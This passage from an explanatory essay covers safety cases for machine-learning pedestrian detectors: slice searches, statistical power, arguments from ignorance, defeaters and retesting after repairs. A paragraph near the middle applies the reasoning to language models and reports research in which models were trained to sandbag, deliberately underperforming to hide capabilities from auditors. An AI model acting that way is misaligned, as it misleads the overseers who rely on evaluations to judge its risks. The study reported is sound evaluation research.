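(138 × 700 + 6 × 500) / (144 × 700) = 98.8%

and the missing 1.2% lies entirely in the six pairs that the developers know least about.

### What the correction costs

The Bonferroni correction makes developers less likely to pursue weaknesses that do not exist, but with a fixed amount of data it also makes the search more likely to overlook real ones that endanger pedestrians. With 250 pedestrians in a slice, the uncorrected test has an 80% chance of flagging a true miss rate of 15%. Correcting for 162 slices lowers that chance to about 25%. A report that mentions only the correction will look more rigorous than one without it, although its search may be much worse at finding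 weaknesses.

Developers can avoid much of this loss by searching with the uncorrected threshold and retesting only the flagged slices on fresh data. If the search flags 20 slices, the retest has to correct for 20 comparisons instead of 162, and each flagged slice needs about 520 new pedestrians. A slice with a true rate of 15% has an 80% chance of being flagged in each test, so it has a 64% chance of being flagged in both. Developers should therefore keep investigating slices that narrowly miss the threshold in the retest. Eight false alarms lead to some unnecessary labelling and filming, but that is less serious than overlooking a group of people whom the car does not detect.

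All of these numbers assume that the pedestrians are independent. Ten consecutive frames of one person are not ten pedestrians, because a detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next. If each person appears in ten frames, and the results for any two of those frames have a correlation of 0.5, then 700 frames are worth only

700 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 127

independent observations. A table of slice sizes should therefore count people and recordings as well as images.

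The number of pedestrians needed per slice also depends on the detector's overall miss rate. The invented detector misses 3.47% of pedestrians, and a five-point gap is easier to see above 3.47% than above 10%. The formula is less reliable at such low rates than an exact calculation, which shows that fewer than 400 pedestrians are needed per slice after correction for 162 slices. The 500 pedestrians with two rare attributes are therefore enough.

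Even the slices of 25 pedestrians with three rare attributes can reveal a very high miss rate, though they cannot rule out a lower one that is still serious. After correction for 834 slices, the test flags such a slice if the detector misses at least seven of the 25. The variant that misses 40% of people with two or more rare attributes would reach seven misses 93% of the time. If the true miss rate were 15%, still more than four times the average, the search would flag the slice only about one time in fourteen.

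### The form of an honest coverage claim

A single percentage cannot express all this. A useful coverage claim names the dimensions, the depth, the smallest slice and the smallest gap that the search could reliably detect there. For the invented detector, it might read:

- Dimensions: the search used nine yes/no attributes, each traced to a term in the ODD description. A list of terms without a label, such as "umbrella", is attached.
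- Depth: it tested all 162 slices defined by one or two attributes.
- Smallest slice: each slice contained at least 500 different pedestrians.
- Smallest detectable gap: in a slice of 500, the search had a chance of about 90% of flagging a miss rate five points above the overall 3.47%. The chance is lower for smaller gaps.
- Not assessed: combinations of three or more attributes, and any property outside the nine.

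The 90% applies only to the statistical test, and only if the labels are right. The detection rate on planted weaknesses measures the whole procedure, including the labelling, so the report should give both.

The claim is narrower than "the test data cover the ODD", but an assessor can use it. An assessor worried about umbrellas can see that nobody tested them, and one who considers five points too many for children can ask for more data on children. Koopman and Fratrik's rule for combinations also suits the entries under "not assessed". The developers either exclude them from the ODD or show in some other way that the vehicle handles them. Exclusion is rarely possible for a pedestrian detector. The developers can bar the car from driving in snow, but they cannot keep partly hidden children with umbrellas off city streets, so they will need footage of such children.

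## What a search that finds nothing supports

A careful coverage claim shows an assessor where the developers looked, but it leaves open what follows if they found nothing there. Suppose the developers of the invented detector search all 162 slices with one or two attributes, retest the suspicious ones on fresh data, and end up with an empty list. They will want to conclude that the detector has no weak slice within the stated limits. Written out in full, their argument is:

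- The developers searched the test data for weak slices.
- If the detector had a weak slice, the search would probably have found it.
- The search found none.
- Therefore, the detector probably has no weak slice.

A search report is good evidence that a search took place and found nothing, but it often contains little evidence that the search would have found a weak slice if one existed. Premise P4 is that the search would have found such a slice. It can hold only if the attributes, the data and the labels (P1 to P3) are good enough.

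### When a lack of evidence counts as evidence

An argument from ignorance draws a conclusion from missing evidence. The standard example is that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Textbooks usually list this kind of argument as a fallacy, but the philosopher Douglas Walton considered that judgment too sweeping. His *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) discusses everyday situations in which people properly reason this way, as well as abuses such as the Salem witchcraft trials.

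In *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002), Wagemans draws a test from Walton's examples. An argument of the form "nobody has shown X, so X is false" is reasonable if the speaker can add that evidence would have turned up if X were true. For example, scientists who conclude that the fungicide quintozene is harmless because nobody has shown that it harms people are relying on experiments that could have revealed harm. The same form of argument fails for God's existence because nobody has run an experiment that would reveal whether God exists. The pedestrian detector's developers add the required claim in the line about what the search would have found. Without that line, their argument would be like arguing that ghosts exist because nobody has shown that they don't.

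Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, whose stricter theory Wagemans compares with Walton's, hold that failing to establish a claim never establishes its opposite. An acquittal means only that nobody proved the defendant guilty, and a hypothesis that survives a test is only unrefuted so far. By this standard, the developers may write "the search found no weak slice" and nothing stronger. That is a good rule for wording a search report, but a safety case has to support a decision about whether the car may drive, and the people deciding need to know how probable a weakness still is.

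Walton also counts it as an argument from ignorance to reason that someone who doesn't know whether a gun is loaded should handle it as if it were. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, objects that this is a rule about prudent action, because the person has learned only that the gun might be loaded. The same distinction applies to the slices that a search report lists as "not assessed". If children with umbrellas are one of those slices, the developers have no grounds for believing that the detector fails on them, but until someone tests it, it is prudent to design the vehicle as if the detector does fail on them.

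Hinton also notes that when John Locke described the argument from ignorance in 1690, he meant a debating tactic in which one side demands that the other either accept an alleged proof or produce a better one. A developer who challenges an assessor to name a slice on which the detector fails is using this tactic. The assessor has no detector to test, and the developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case.

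### What counts as an exhaustive search

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) list 33 fallacies in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, including "arguing from ignorance", which means supporting a claim by citing a lack of evidence against it. Their example is a claim in a safety case that the list of hazards is complete because no evidence of further hazards exists, with no mention of any effort to look for them. They exempt arguments that cite a "sufficiently-exhaustive search for counter-evidence" that found none.

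The difficulty lies in the word "sufficiently". In the example where annotators entered "adult" for 19 in 20 of the partly hidden children, suppose the search skips any slice with fewer than 400 pedestrians. Only 100 pedestrians are labelled both "child" and "partly hidden", so the search skips that slice and tests the other 161. None of them exceeds the margin, since the miss rate is 3.6% for labelled children and 5.2% for partly hidden "adults". The search is exhaustive in the sense that it tests over 99% of the slices, yet it finds nothing, even though the detector misses half of the 2,000 partly hidden children. The safety argument depends on whether the search could have found the weakness, and a count of the slices tested does not show that.

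One empty result can mean little, as the study behind the taxonomy shows. Two of its authors independently looked for fallacies in three published safety cases. In the case for a Swiss repository for radioactive waste, one reviewer found none, and the other found two that both later accepted. Someone who had seen only the first reviewer's report would have had no reason to doubt it. In the diagrams for a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, one reviewer flagged 15 fallacies and the other 18. Of the 29 distinct fallacies, they agreed on only four, all of the same type. One reviewer had stopped marking repeats of a single faulty inference, which explains much of the disagreement about that type. It does not explain the disagreement about the 13 fallacies of other types, each of which only one reviewer flagged.

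### How far an empty result should move an assessor

Bayes' rule shows how much an empty result is worth. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the detector has a weak slice, and let *d* be the search's detection rate. If the search never reports a weakness that isn't there, the probability of a weak slice after an empty result is

π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)]

To see why, imagine 1,000 detectors, half of which have a weak slice. A search with a detection rate of 0.9 exposes 450 of the 500 weak ones. The other 50 produce empty lists, as do all 500 sound ones. So 50 of the 550 detectors with empty lists are weak, or about 9%. The result depends heavily on both inputs:

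| Detection rate | Chance of a weak slice after an empty search, if it was 50% before | The same, if it was 95% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 94% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% |

For a detector that nobody has searched before, the 95% column is probably more realistic. Gannamaneni and colleagues reported weak slices for all three pedestrian detectors they searched, although some of those findings are doubtful. If 95% is right, then even after a search that catches nine weaknesses in ten finds nothing, the detector is more likely than not to have a weak slice. The search would still be good evidence, because it cuts the odds of a weak slice tenfold, but the developers could not claim that the detector probably has none.

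The detection rate in the formula must also match the type of weakness being considered. The search that found 16 of 20 planted weaknesses would lower a prior of 50% to 17%, but the confidence interval for its detection rate gives a range of 6% to 31%. If the search found only two of the six planted combinations, an assessor concerned about combinations should use a detection rate of one third, which lowers the prior only to 40%.

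A detector can also have several weaknesses at once. Suppose there are ten kinds of weakness, each with an independent 20% chance of being present, and the search has an 80% chance of finding each one that is present. If the search finds nothing, the chance of each particular weakness falls below 5%, but the chance that at least one of the ten is present is still 39%, down from 89%. An empty search can therefore justify dismissing each weakness individually without justifying a claim in the safety case that there are none.

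Real searches do report weaknesses that aren't there. If a search with a detection rate of 0.9 also reports a weakness in 30% of sound detectors, fewer sound detectors produce an empty list, and the 9% in the table rises to 12.5%. False alarms also help check the search itself. An uncorrected search of 162 slices should produce about eight false alarms on a detector whose miss rate is the same everywhere. If the tests were independent, it would produce none only about once in 4,000 runs. The slices overlap, so an empty list is less improbable than that, but an assessor who sees one before any retest should still ask whether the script was working.

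### Five searches with the same blind spot

Developers can repeat the search. If five searches each have a detection rate of 0.5 and fail independently, a weak slice escapes all five with a probability of 1 in 32. Finding nothing then lowers a 50% prior probability that such a slice exists to 3%. If all five overlook the same half of the possible weaknesses, the first search lowers the probability to 33% and the other four add nothing. Listing five empty searches in a safety case does not show whether they fail independently.

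Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, warn that engineers who combine different vehicle components for safety should not assume that these fail independently. The engineers should base estimates of the correlation on experimental data where they can. The same advice applies to searches. Suppose the developers run all five searches on the same 20 planted weaknesses, and each search finds ten. If the searches were independent, on average fewer than one of the 20 would escape all five. If six escape, the combined detection rate is 70%, and the five empty results leave a 23% probability that a weakness remains.

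Five runs of a search with different settings but the same nine attributes share every labelling error and every missing attribute. A search over named attributes, a clustering method, and a panel of people who describe missed pedestrians in their own words share fewer flaws, although all three depend on the same images. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* recommends diverse verification methods where the evidence itself is in doubt.

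For a weakness outside the searched dimensions, the detection rate is close to zero, so finding nothing does not change the probability that the weakness exists. If the chance of a weakness involving umbrellas was 50% before a search over the nine attributes, it is still 50% afterwards, however many times the developers repeat the search. This also limits what they can claim about the detector as a whole. If there is a 50% chance of a weakness within the nine attributes and an independent 50% chance of one outside them, even a perfect search within the nine cannot raise the probability that the detector has no weakness above 50%.

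The developers might argue that a detector that copes with partly hidden people may also cope with umbrellas, since an umbrella hides part of a person. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and if it is true, a search that found nothing is some evidence about conditions outside the dimensions it covered. But the hypothesis is a claim about how the network works, so the developers would have to test it. It would be easier to test the detector directly on photographs of people with umbrellas.

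### Tests without failures

If *n* independent tests, each with the same probability *p* of failing, produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. This "rule of three" holds because the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

*Estimating the Probability of Failure When Testing Reveals No Failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) derives Bayesian estimates for software that has passed every test. If every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before testing, the expected failure probability after *n* tests without a failure is 1/(*n* + 2). The formulas also allow other prior beliefs and can account for how often each input occurs in use.

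Imagine that the invented detector's car drives past 3,000 different pedestrians, chosen at random from city traffic. It sees each of them in many frames and fails to register none of them. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the Bayesian estimate is 0.03%. Both figures are averages over all pedestrians. A slice that makes up a share *q* of pedestrians could have a failure rate of up to 0.1%/*q* without pushing the average above the bound:

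| Slice | Expected number among the 3,000 | Failure rate that the result cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Children | 150 | 2% |
| Partly hidden children | 30 | 10% |
| Pedestrians with two given rare attributes | 7.5 | 40% |
| Pedestrians with three given rare attributes | 0.4 | 100% |

A car that never detected anyone with three particular rare attributes would probably have passed this test. A related error is inferring the properties of the parts from those of the whole, which Greenwell and colleagues call "fallacious division".

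The bound also stops applying when the mix of pedestrians changes. If partly hidden children make up 10% of the people outside a primary school instead of 1%, a failure rate of 10% among them makes the overall failure rate there at least 1%, ten times the bound. The formulas of Miller and colleagues can account for this change, but only if somebody knows the new mix and has enough tests of each type of pedestrian.

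To bound the failure rate of one slice at 1% with 95% confidence, the developers need to test about 300 members of that slice and see no failures. For partly hidden children, they can either sample about 30,000 pedestrians at random or deliberately seek out 300 such children. To be 95% confident about all 162 slices at once, they need roughly 800 members of each slice, because the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 8.

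The rule can't be used to bound the share of all slices that are weak, because the 162 slices the search tested are the ones with the fewest attributes, not a random sample, and because each test can miss a weakness. Even if the rule did apply, finding no weak slices among the 162 would show that at most 3/162, or 1.9%, of all slices are weak, which would allow more than 360 weak slices out of 19,682.

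The rule is much more useful for measuring the search. If the developers plant 29 weaknesses of one kind and the search finds them all, they can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of weaknesses of that kind. If it misses one, they need 46 planted weaknesses to make the same claim. This is little work compared with 30,000 pedestrians, but it shows only how well the search finds weaknesses like the planted ones.

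### Confirmation bias

The detection rate depends on the people who run the search as well as on the procedure, and those people usually hope to find nothing. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises this as a general objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She says that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Her remedy, which is close to Hawkins's, is that safety analysis should try to show that the system is unsafe.

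Greenwell and colleagues left "wishful thinking" out of their taxonomy of fallacies because nobody is likely to write in a safety case that a claim is true because they want it to be. In a slice search, it would appear as ordinary technical decisions. An engineer raises the minimum slice size because the small slices "look noisy", or dismisses a suspicious slice as a labelling problem without checking the labels. Each decision may be defensible. But if the procedure finds 80% of weak slices and the engineers then wrongly dismiss a quarter of those, the effective detection rate is 60%. If the probability that a weak slice exists was 50% before the search, an empty final list lowers it to 29%. The safety case, using the 80% rate, would claim 17%.

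Developers can reduce this bias by fixing the search settings before they see any results and logging every run, so that nobody can try four configurations and report only the one that found nothing. The outsider who plants weaknesses can run them through the whole process, including the meeting where engineers decide which slices to dismiss, so that the measured detection rate includes the effect of the engineers' bias. Rewarding searchers for the weaknesses they find would also help.

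### Arguing by eliminating doubts

Another remedy is to change the form of the argument. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, propose this in *Eliminative Argumentation*. The authors of the safety case write down the reasons why it might be wrong and then try to eliminate each one. Their confidence should grow as they eliminate doubts, so adding another favourable test result achieves nothing unless it removes a doubt. A stated reason for doubt is a defeater, and there are three kinds:

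- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is correct.

Goodenough and colleagues record confidence as a count, such as five of seven defeaters eliminated, and do not convert it into a probability. This avoids false precision, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, so the reader has to check which two remain.

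*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes defeaters part of a broader method that aims for a safety case in which no credible remaining doubt would change the decision. The people writing the case investigate each defeater and record the outcome. They may refute it, change the argument or the system in response, or accept it as a residual doubt and justify doing so.

Both methods counter confirmation bias because an engineer who has to list doubts will be embarrassed by a short list. But both still rely on an argument from ignorance. "We eliminated every defeater that we could think of" supports the claim only if the authors would probably have thought of the important ones. An assessor can test this by asking a second team to list defeaters before it sees the first list. If the lists hardly overlap, as with the two reviewers of the airspace diagrams, there are probably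 more defeaters that neither team found.

Burton's lecture slides, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, are a good source of defeaters for a pedestrian detector, although they present them as questions about assurance claim points. Burton asks whether the engineers have interpreted the test results correctly, and whether several causes of failure could be too entangled to identify separately. For the second question, he recommends a systematic safety analysis supported by targeted experiments.

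### Three defeaters for the pedestrian detector

In the earlier example of an invented detector, children were badly labelled and the search returned an empty list. The claim is that no sufficiently large slice has a miss rate more than five percentage points above the overall 3.47%.

**"The labels hide a weak slice."** This defeater undermines the evidence. A second team relabels 300 pedestrians whom the detector missed and 300 whom it found. The team watches the whole video, because a child behind a car usually steps into view at some point. Partly hidden children account for 1,000 of the 6,940 misses, so about 43 of the 300 missed pedestrians should be partly hidden children, and about 41 of those will be labeled "adult". The team should find only one or two such errors among the 300 detected pedestrians. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The defeater stands, so the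 developers have to correct the labels and search again, and the second search will find the weakness.

**"The search would have come back empty even if there were a weak slice."** This doubt undercuts the inference, because the conclusion would not follow even from perfect data. Suppose that, after correcting the labels, the developers test the search on 29 planted combinations of attributes and it finds 20 (69%), too few to eliminate the doubt. All nine misses are combinations of two rare attributes, which the scoring rule penalises for their small size. The developers change the rule and repeat the test with 29 new combinations, because the old ones can no longer show how well the search finds weaknesses it wasn't adjusted to find. If it now finds all 29, they can consider this defeater eliminated for combinations of that kind.

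The defeater "The detector misses people under umbrellas" directly rebuts the claim, and no further search over the nine attributes can answer it. The developers film 400 different people with umbrellas, and the detector misses 14 of them, or 3.5%. The true miss rate is therefore below about 5.5% with 95% confidence, within the margin of 8.47%. This eliminates the defeater for umbrellas, but it doesn't show how well the detector finds people on crutches or people carrying a mattress.

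A fourth defeater, "there is a weakness involving some property that nobody has thought of", would cover all of these at once, but nobody can eliminate it, so it remains what *Assurance 2.0* calls a residual doubt. The developers can reduce it with blind descriptions of missed pedestrians and with reports from the field, and the vehicle's other sensors may limit the harm. It still belongs in the safety case, since it is probably the doubt that matters most.

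### The dispute over numerical confidence

Some researchers want to go further and calculate a single figure for confidence in the whole argument. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They object that an earlier safety case for the system had no quantitative way to assess how far to trust its claims. They instead use a Bayesian network, which models how the probabilities of different statements depend on one another. The network combines doubts about the training data, the model's robustness and the testing with conditions such as fog and poor light. While the car is moving, the network uses current measurements to compute an expected level of safety and its variance.

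*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) examined proposals for calculating confidence. The proposals usually included an example with a plausible result but hardly ever tested whether the numbers were trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway, both NASA researchers, constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible results. They concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

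In the running example, suppose experts give P1, P2 and P4 a confidence of 0.95 each, then discover that the labels are useless and give P3 a 0. Averaging the four gives 0.71, which looks like moderate confidence even though the search is worthless. Multiplying them correctly gives 0, but the product also depends on how many parts the argument is divided into.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose judging the logic first. If a necessary premise fails, the argument is unsound and no calculation is needed. They use numbers only afterwards, to weigh the evidence for the premises of an otherwise sound argument. This resolves the averaging example but not the question of where the numbers come from, because an expert who assigns 0.95 to "the nine attributes are the right ones" has no experiment to base it on. The 0.95 is arguably an example of "pseudo-precision", which Greenwell and colleagues include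 in their list of mathematical fallacies.

A second reply is that leaving out the numbers doesn't avoid the judgement. An assessor who finds an empty list "convincing" is behaving as if the detection rate were high and the prior probability of a weakness were not high, and nobody can check either belief unless it is stated. In the Bayesian table, the answer ranges from 9% to 94% depending on these beliefs.

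The objection is much stronger against the prior than against the detection rate, which comes from an experiment that another team can repeat. The prior is a matter of judgement, and assessors will differ on it. A safety case can therefore report the detection rate *d* and let readers choose their own prior. Since an empty result multiplies the odds of a weak slice by 1 − *d*, it is enough to write: "On planted weaknesses of these kinds, the search had a detection rate of 90%, so an empty result reduces the odds of such a weakness by a factor of ten." An assessor who started at 50% arrives at 9%, and one who started at 95% arrives at 66% and asks for more evidence. Both can see that their remaining disagreement comes from their priors.

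Numbers such as those of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance may also be more useful for comparing conditions than as absolute values. If the computed safety level falls sharply in fog, slowing the car down may be a good decision even if nobody could defend the exact figure.

### The same inference for language models

Developers of large language models rely on this inference when they argue that a model cannot do something dangerous because testers tried to make it do so and failed. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues) describes how, in 2025, OpenAI had researchers train one of its gpt-oss models further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before it released the models' weights. The resulting model still fell short of another OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. This is better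 evidence than failing to elicit the capability with prompts alone, because further training is more likely to bring out an ability that the model has. Developers can test such methods by hiding a capability and seeing whether testers find it, much as they can test a search for weak slices by planting some. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues (2025), working with the UK AI Security Institute, had one team train some of five models to underperform deliberately, and another team could not reliably tell which. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform. As with pedestrians, a failed attempt supports a safety claim only to the extent that the same attempt succeeds when there is something to find.

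## Showing that the weaknesses found were addressed

When a slice search does find something, the developers have a list, and premise P5 is that they addressed every weakness on it. "Addressed" could mean anything from a retrained model to a meeting at which somebody decided not to worry. For a safety case, the developers should be able to show four things for each weak slice:

- a recorded decision about what to do, with the name of the person who took it;
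- a criterion for success, set before anyone tried a repair;
- a result that meets the criterion, on data that nobody used to find or repair the weakness;
- a reason why the remaining errors are tolerable.

The team has to set the criterion before it sees the retrained model's results, because those results would influence its choice. If a retrained detector misses 14% of partly hidden children, down from 50%, a team without a limit will be tempted to set one at 15%. The criterion also needs an absolute limit, like safe.trAIn's verifiable requirements. Suppose retraining lowers the miss rate for these children to 10.5% but raises the overall miss rate from 3.47% to 6%. The gap between the two rates is now 4.5 points, which is within the five-point margin, but only because the detector got worse for other people.

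*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a newer account of AMLAS, calls for a development log that justifies each decision. AMLAS requires independent verification, which also keeps information about the test data from leaking to the developers.

### Five possible decisions

| Decision | What the developers claim | Evidence it needs |
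|---|---|---|
| Removed | The slice is no longer weak | A result on fresh data within the margin and the absolute limit, and results for all other slices |
| Reduced | The miss rate is lower, but the slice is still weak | The same tests, an upper bound on the remaining miss rate, and a reason why the vehicle can tolerate it |
| Guarded against at run time | The detector still fails, but another part of the vehicle compensates | The share of these particular misses that the safeguard catches, and the number of needless interventions |
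| Excluded from the ODD | The vehicle will not operate where the slice occurs | The revised ODD, and tests showing that the vehicle recognises the boundary in time |
| Accepted | Nothing needs to change | An estimate of how often the misses occur and what harm they do, and approval from someone with the authority to accept the risk |

The first two decisions require tests of the other slices because retraining can reduce performance on them, and a pedestrian detector must still find everyone it found before. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), which concerns medical devices whose AI changes over time, uses "retention" for an updated model's performance on earlier data sets. Low retention may be a concern if those data sets represent part of the population that the device currently serves.

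Burton wants a separate "diagnostic coverage", the share of errors that a run-time safeguard detects, for each class of error. The invented detector misses 6,940 pedestrians, of whom 1,000 are partly hidden children. A safeguard that caught none of these children but all the other missed pedestrians would still have an overall coverage of 86%.

The type of safeguard also matters. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that check whether the system is inside its ODD, monitors that reject inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that look for signs that the model is failing. Partly hidden children are inside the ODD, and the training data may contain plenty of them, so only the last type is likely to help.

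*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) provides three measures for such a monitor, which *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies to automated driving. If the monitor catches 700 of the 1,000 misses, those 700 are its safety gain and the other 300 are the residual hazard. The availability cost is the performance lost to interventions, such as braking when no one is there. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes evaluations that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor to show which accidents it prevents and when it intervenes needlessly.

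Excluding a slice from the ODD works only if the vehicle can recognise the boundary without the detector that fails on that slice. If the detector misses partly hidden children, the vehicle can't follow a rule against driving near them. A rule against driving on streets lined with parked cars could work, because a map or a laser scanner can identify those streets.

### Why the worst slice seems to improve by itself

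Imagine a detector that misses exactly 10% of the pedestrians in every slice, so it has no systematic weakness. Its developers test 162 slices of 100 pedestrians each. Treat the slices as independent, although real ones overlap. The number of misses per slice then has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The highest of 162 such numbers typically lies about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst slice will show a miss rate of about

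10% + 2.7 × 3% ≈ 18%

The developers record this slice as a weakness, retrain the model and test it on 100 fresh pedestrians from the same slice. Even if the retraining changed nothing, they will measure a miss rate of about 10%. A rate of 18% or more would occur only about once in 100 such tests. The developers would then report in the safety case that the repair nearly halved the miss rate.

This is the "winner's curse". *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that picking the candidate with the best observed result biases that result upwards. Here the "winner" is the slice with the highest miss rate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, finds that the bias shrinks as samples or the differences between candidates grow. With 2,500 pedestrians per slice, the worst of the 162 slices would show a miss rate of only about 11.6%.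 The effect also hardly matters for the invented detector's real weakness, because 1,000 misses among 2,000 children is far too many to be luck. It matters most for small slices just above the margin.

Statistical corrections can help when fresh data are scarce, but they are imperfect. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) presents a correction for clinical trials that removes most of the bias, but the remaining error is of the same order as the standard error. *Valuing Winners* finds that aggressive corrections can overshoot.

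The developers should run both the old and the new model on the same fresh data, because testing only the new model would not show whether the repair worked. In this example, both models would miss about 10% of the pedestrians, so the comparison would show no improvement.

Retesting on the original 100 pedestrians can mislead even more. If the developers added those images to the training data, the network may have learned those particular pictures. If they only used the images to choose among several repaired models, the chosen model may still have scored well partly by luck. Suppose ten retrained models all have a true miss rate of 10%. If their results were independent, the best would show a miss rate of about 6%. The recorded miss rate would fall from 18% to 6%, but pedestrians would be no safer. The effect is smaller in practice because versions of one model tend to miss the same people.

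### Many rounds on one test set

Developers who work through a long list of weaknesses may use the same test set dozens of times. Each result influences what they try next, so the model gradually adapts to the test set even if they never train on its images.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used random data to show that a test set can overstate a classifier's accuracy if it was also used to choose the classifier's attributes. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 attributes each, gave each point one of two labels at random, and split the points into a training half and a test half. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new points. They kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and built a classifier from the 500 of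 these with the strongest training correlations. Its accuracy was over 63% on the test half, which had been used only to choose the attributes.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the usual statistical guarantee for a test set becomes worthless once the number of adaptive rounds reaches the number of test examples. For a slice of 100 pedestrians, that would be 100 rounds.

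There is good evidence that reusing a test set often does less harm in practice than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used image collections. Most models scored lower on the new sets, but the researchers found little or no overfitting from years of reuse, and the models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. However, this evidence is about overall accuracy on large test sets (ImageNet's has 50,000 images), whereas a weak slice may contain only a few hundred pedestrians. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) also shows that, in the worst case, overfitting takes fewer rounds when there are fewer possible answers, and a detector's result on one pedestrian has only two, found or missed.

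The simplest remedy, given in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), is to use the old test set only for development after each round and take a new one for the next test. If new data are too expensive, the developers can limit what they learn from each test. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, some of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, study such a procedure in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). It tells developers only whether a modified model passed.

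The developers can still adapt to a series of passes and failures, so the procedure has to correct for every model they might have submitted. With five rounds, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible tests. A Bonferroni correction reduces the permitted chance of a false pass from 5% to 0.16% per test. Feng and colleagues develop less strict corrections, partly by accounting for how similar the modified models are.

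Closing a single weakness is easier, because the developers stop at the first pass. They reach the fifth test only if the first four failed, so there are only five possible tests, and each can have a 1% chance of a false pass. Each test then needs roughly 60% more pedestrians than a single test at 5%. Using a new test set for each attempt would not remove the need for this correction, because useless repairs would still get five chances to pass.

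### When the label is not the cause

The label of a weak slice may not describe the cause of the weakness, as with SMIRK's "male" slice. Suppose the invented detector misses 15% of people carrying luggage because the developers filmed most of them outside a station where a glass roof casts striped shadows. The developers collect thousands of pictures of travellers at an airport, retrain, and test on fresh pictures from the same airport. The miss rate is 3%, so they close the record. The detector still misses people in striped shadows, with or without luggage.

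*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila, 2023) proposes a test of whether the attribute that defines two slices causes the difference in performance between them. Each pedestrian in one slice is matched with the most similar pedestrian in the other, based on all the other recorded attributes. If the difference disappears among the matched pairs, the defining attribute is probably not the cause.

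They tried this on images from a driving simulator, in which a network marked pedestrians pixel by pixel. The simulator uses a fixed set of digital figures, and the network did worst on figures 9 and 23. The researchers compared each with the four figures on which the network did best, matching pedestrians by distance, visibility, size and position in the image. The table shows the difference in average overlap score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

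| Figure | Difference before matching | Difference after matching |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.16 to 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| 23 | 0.18 to 0.20 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

Figure 9 did badly mainly because it appeared in difficult situations, so more pictures of it would probably not help. Figure 23 itself seems to be hard for the network. Gannamaneni and colleagues did not retrain the network to check either conclusion. They also left out pedestrians whom the network missed completely, who matter most for safety.

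Matching can account only for recorded attributes. If "striped shadow" has no label, luggage will still look like the cause. The average over all pairs can also hide a weakness that depends on a combination of attributes. In the running example, matching children with adults would seem to confirm a weakness on children in general, unless the developers listed the pairs separately and saw that only the partly hidden children do worse.

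### What a sound argument for a measure needs

Even a real improvement in a test result does not show that a measure makes the vehicle safer. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) sets out what else such an argument needs, using the example of a detector that draws boxes around pedestrians in plain view but sometimes makes the boxes too small.

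Cheng and colleagues begin by replacing intersection over union, which measures how closely the predicted box matches the label. A box can score above 0.5 and still leave part of a person outside, where the car may treat the road as free. A much larger box can score below 0.5, although a car that never enters the box cannot hit the person. They therefore count a detection as safe only if the predicted box fully contains the labelled one.

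Their measure follows from this definition. The developers look for the largest enlargement that any predicted box in the training data needs, and in operation they enlarge every box by that amount. In the example, this makes each box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. The first version of the argument rests on two claims:

- E1: whatever holds for the detector on the training data holds throughout the ODD.
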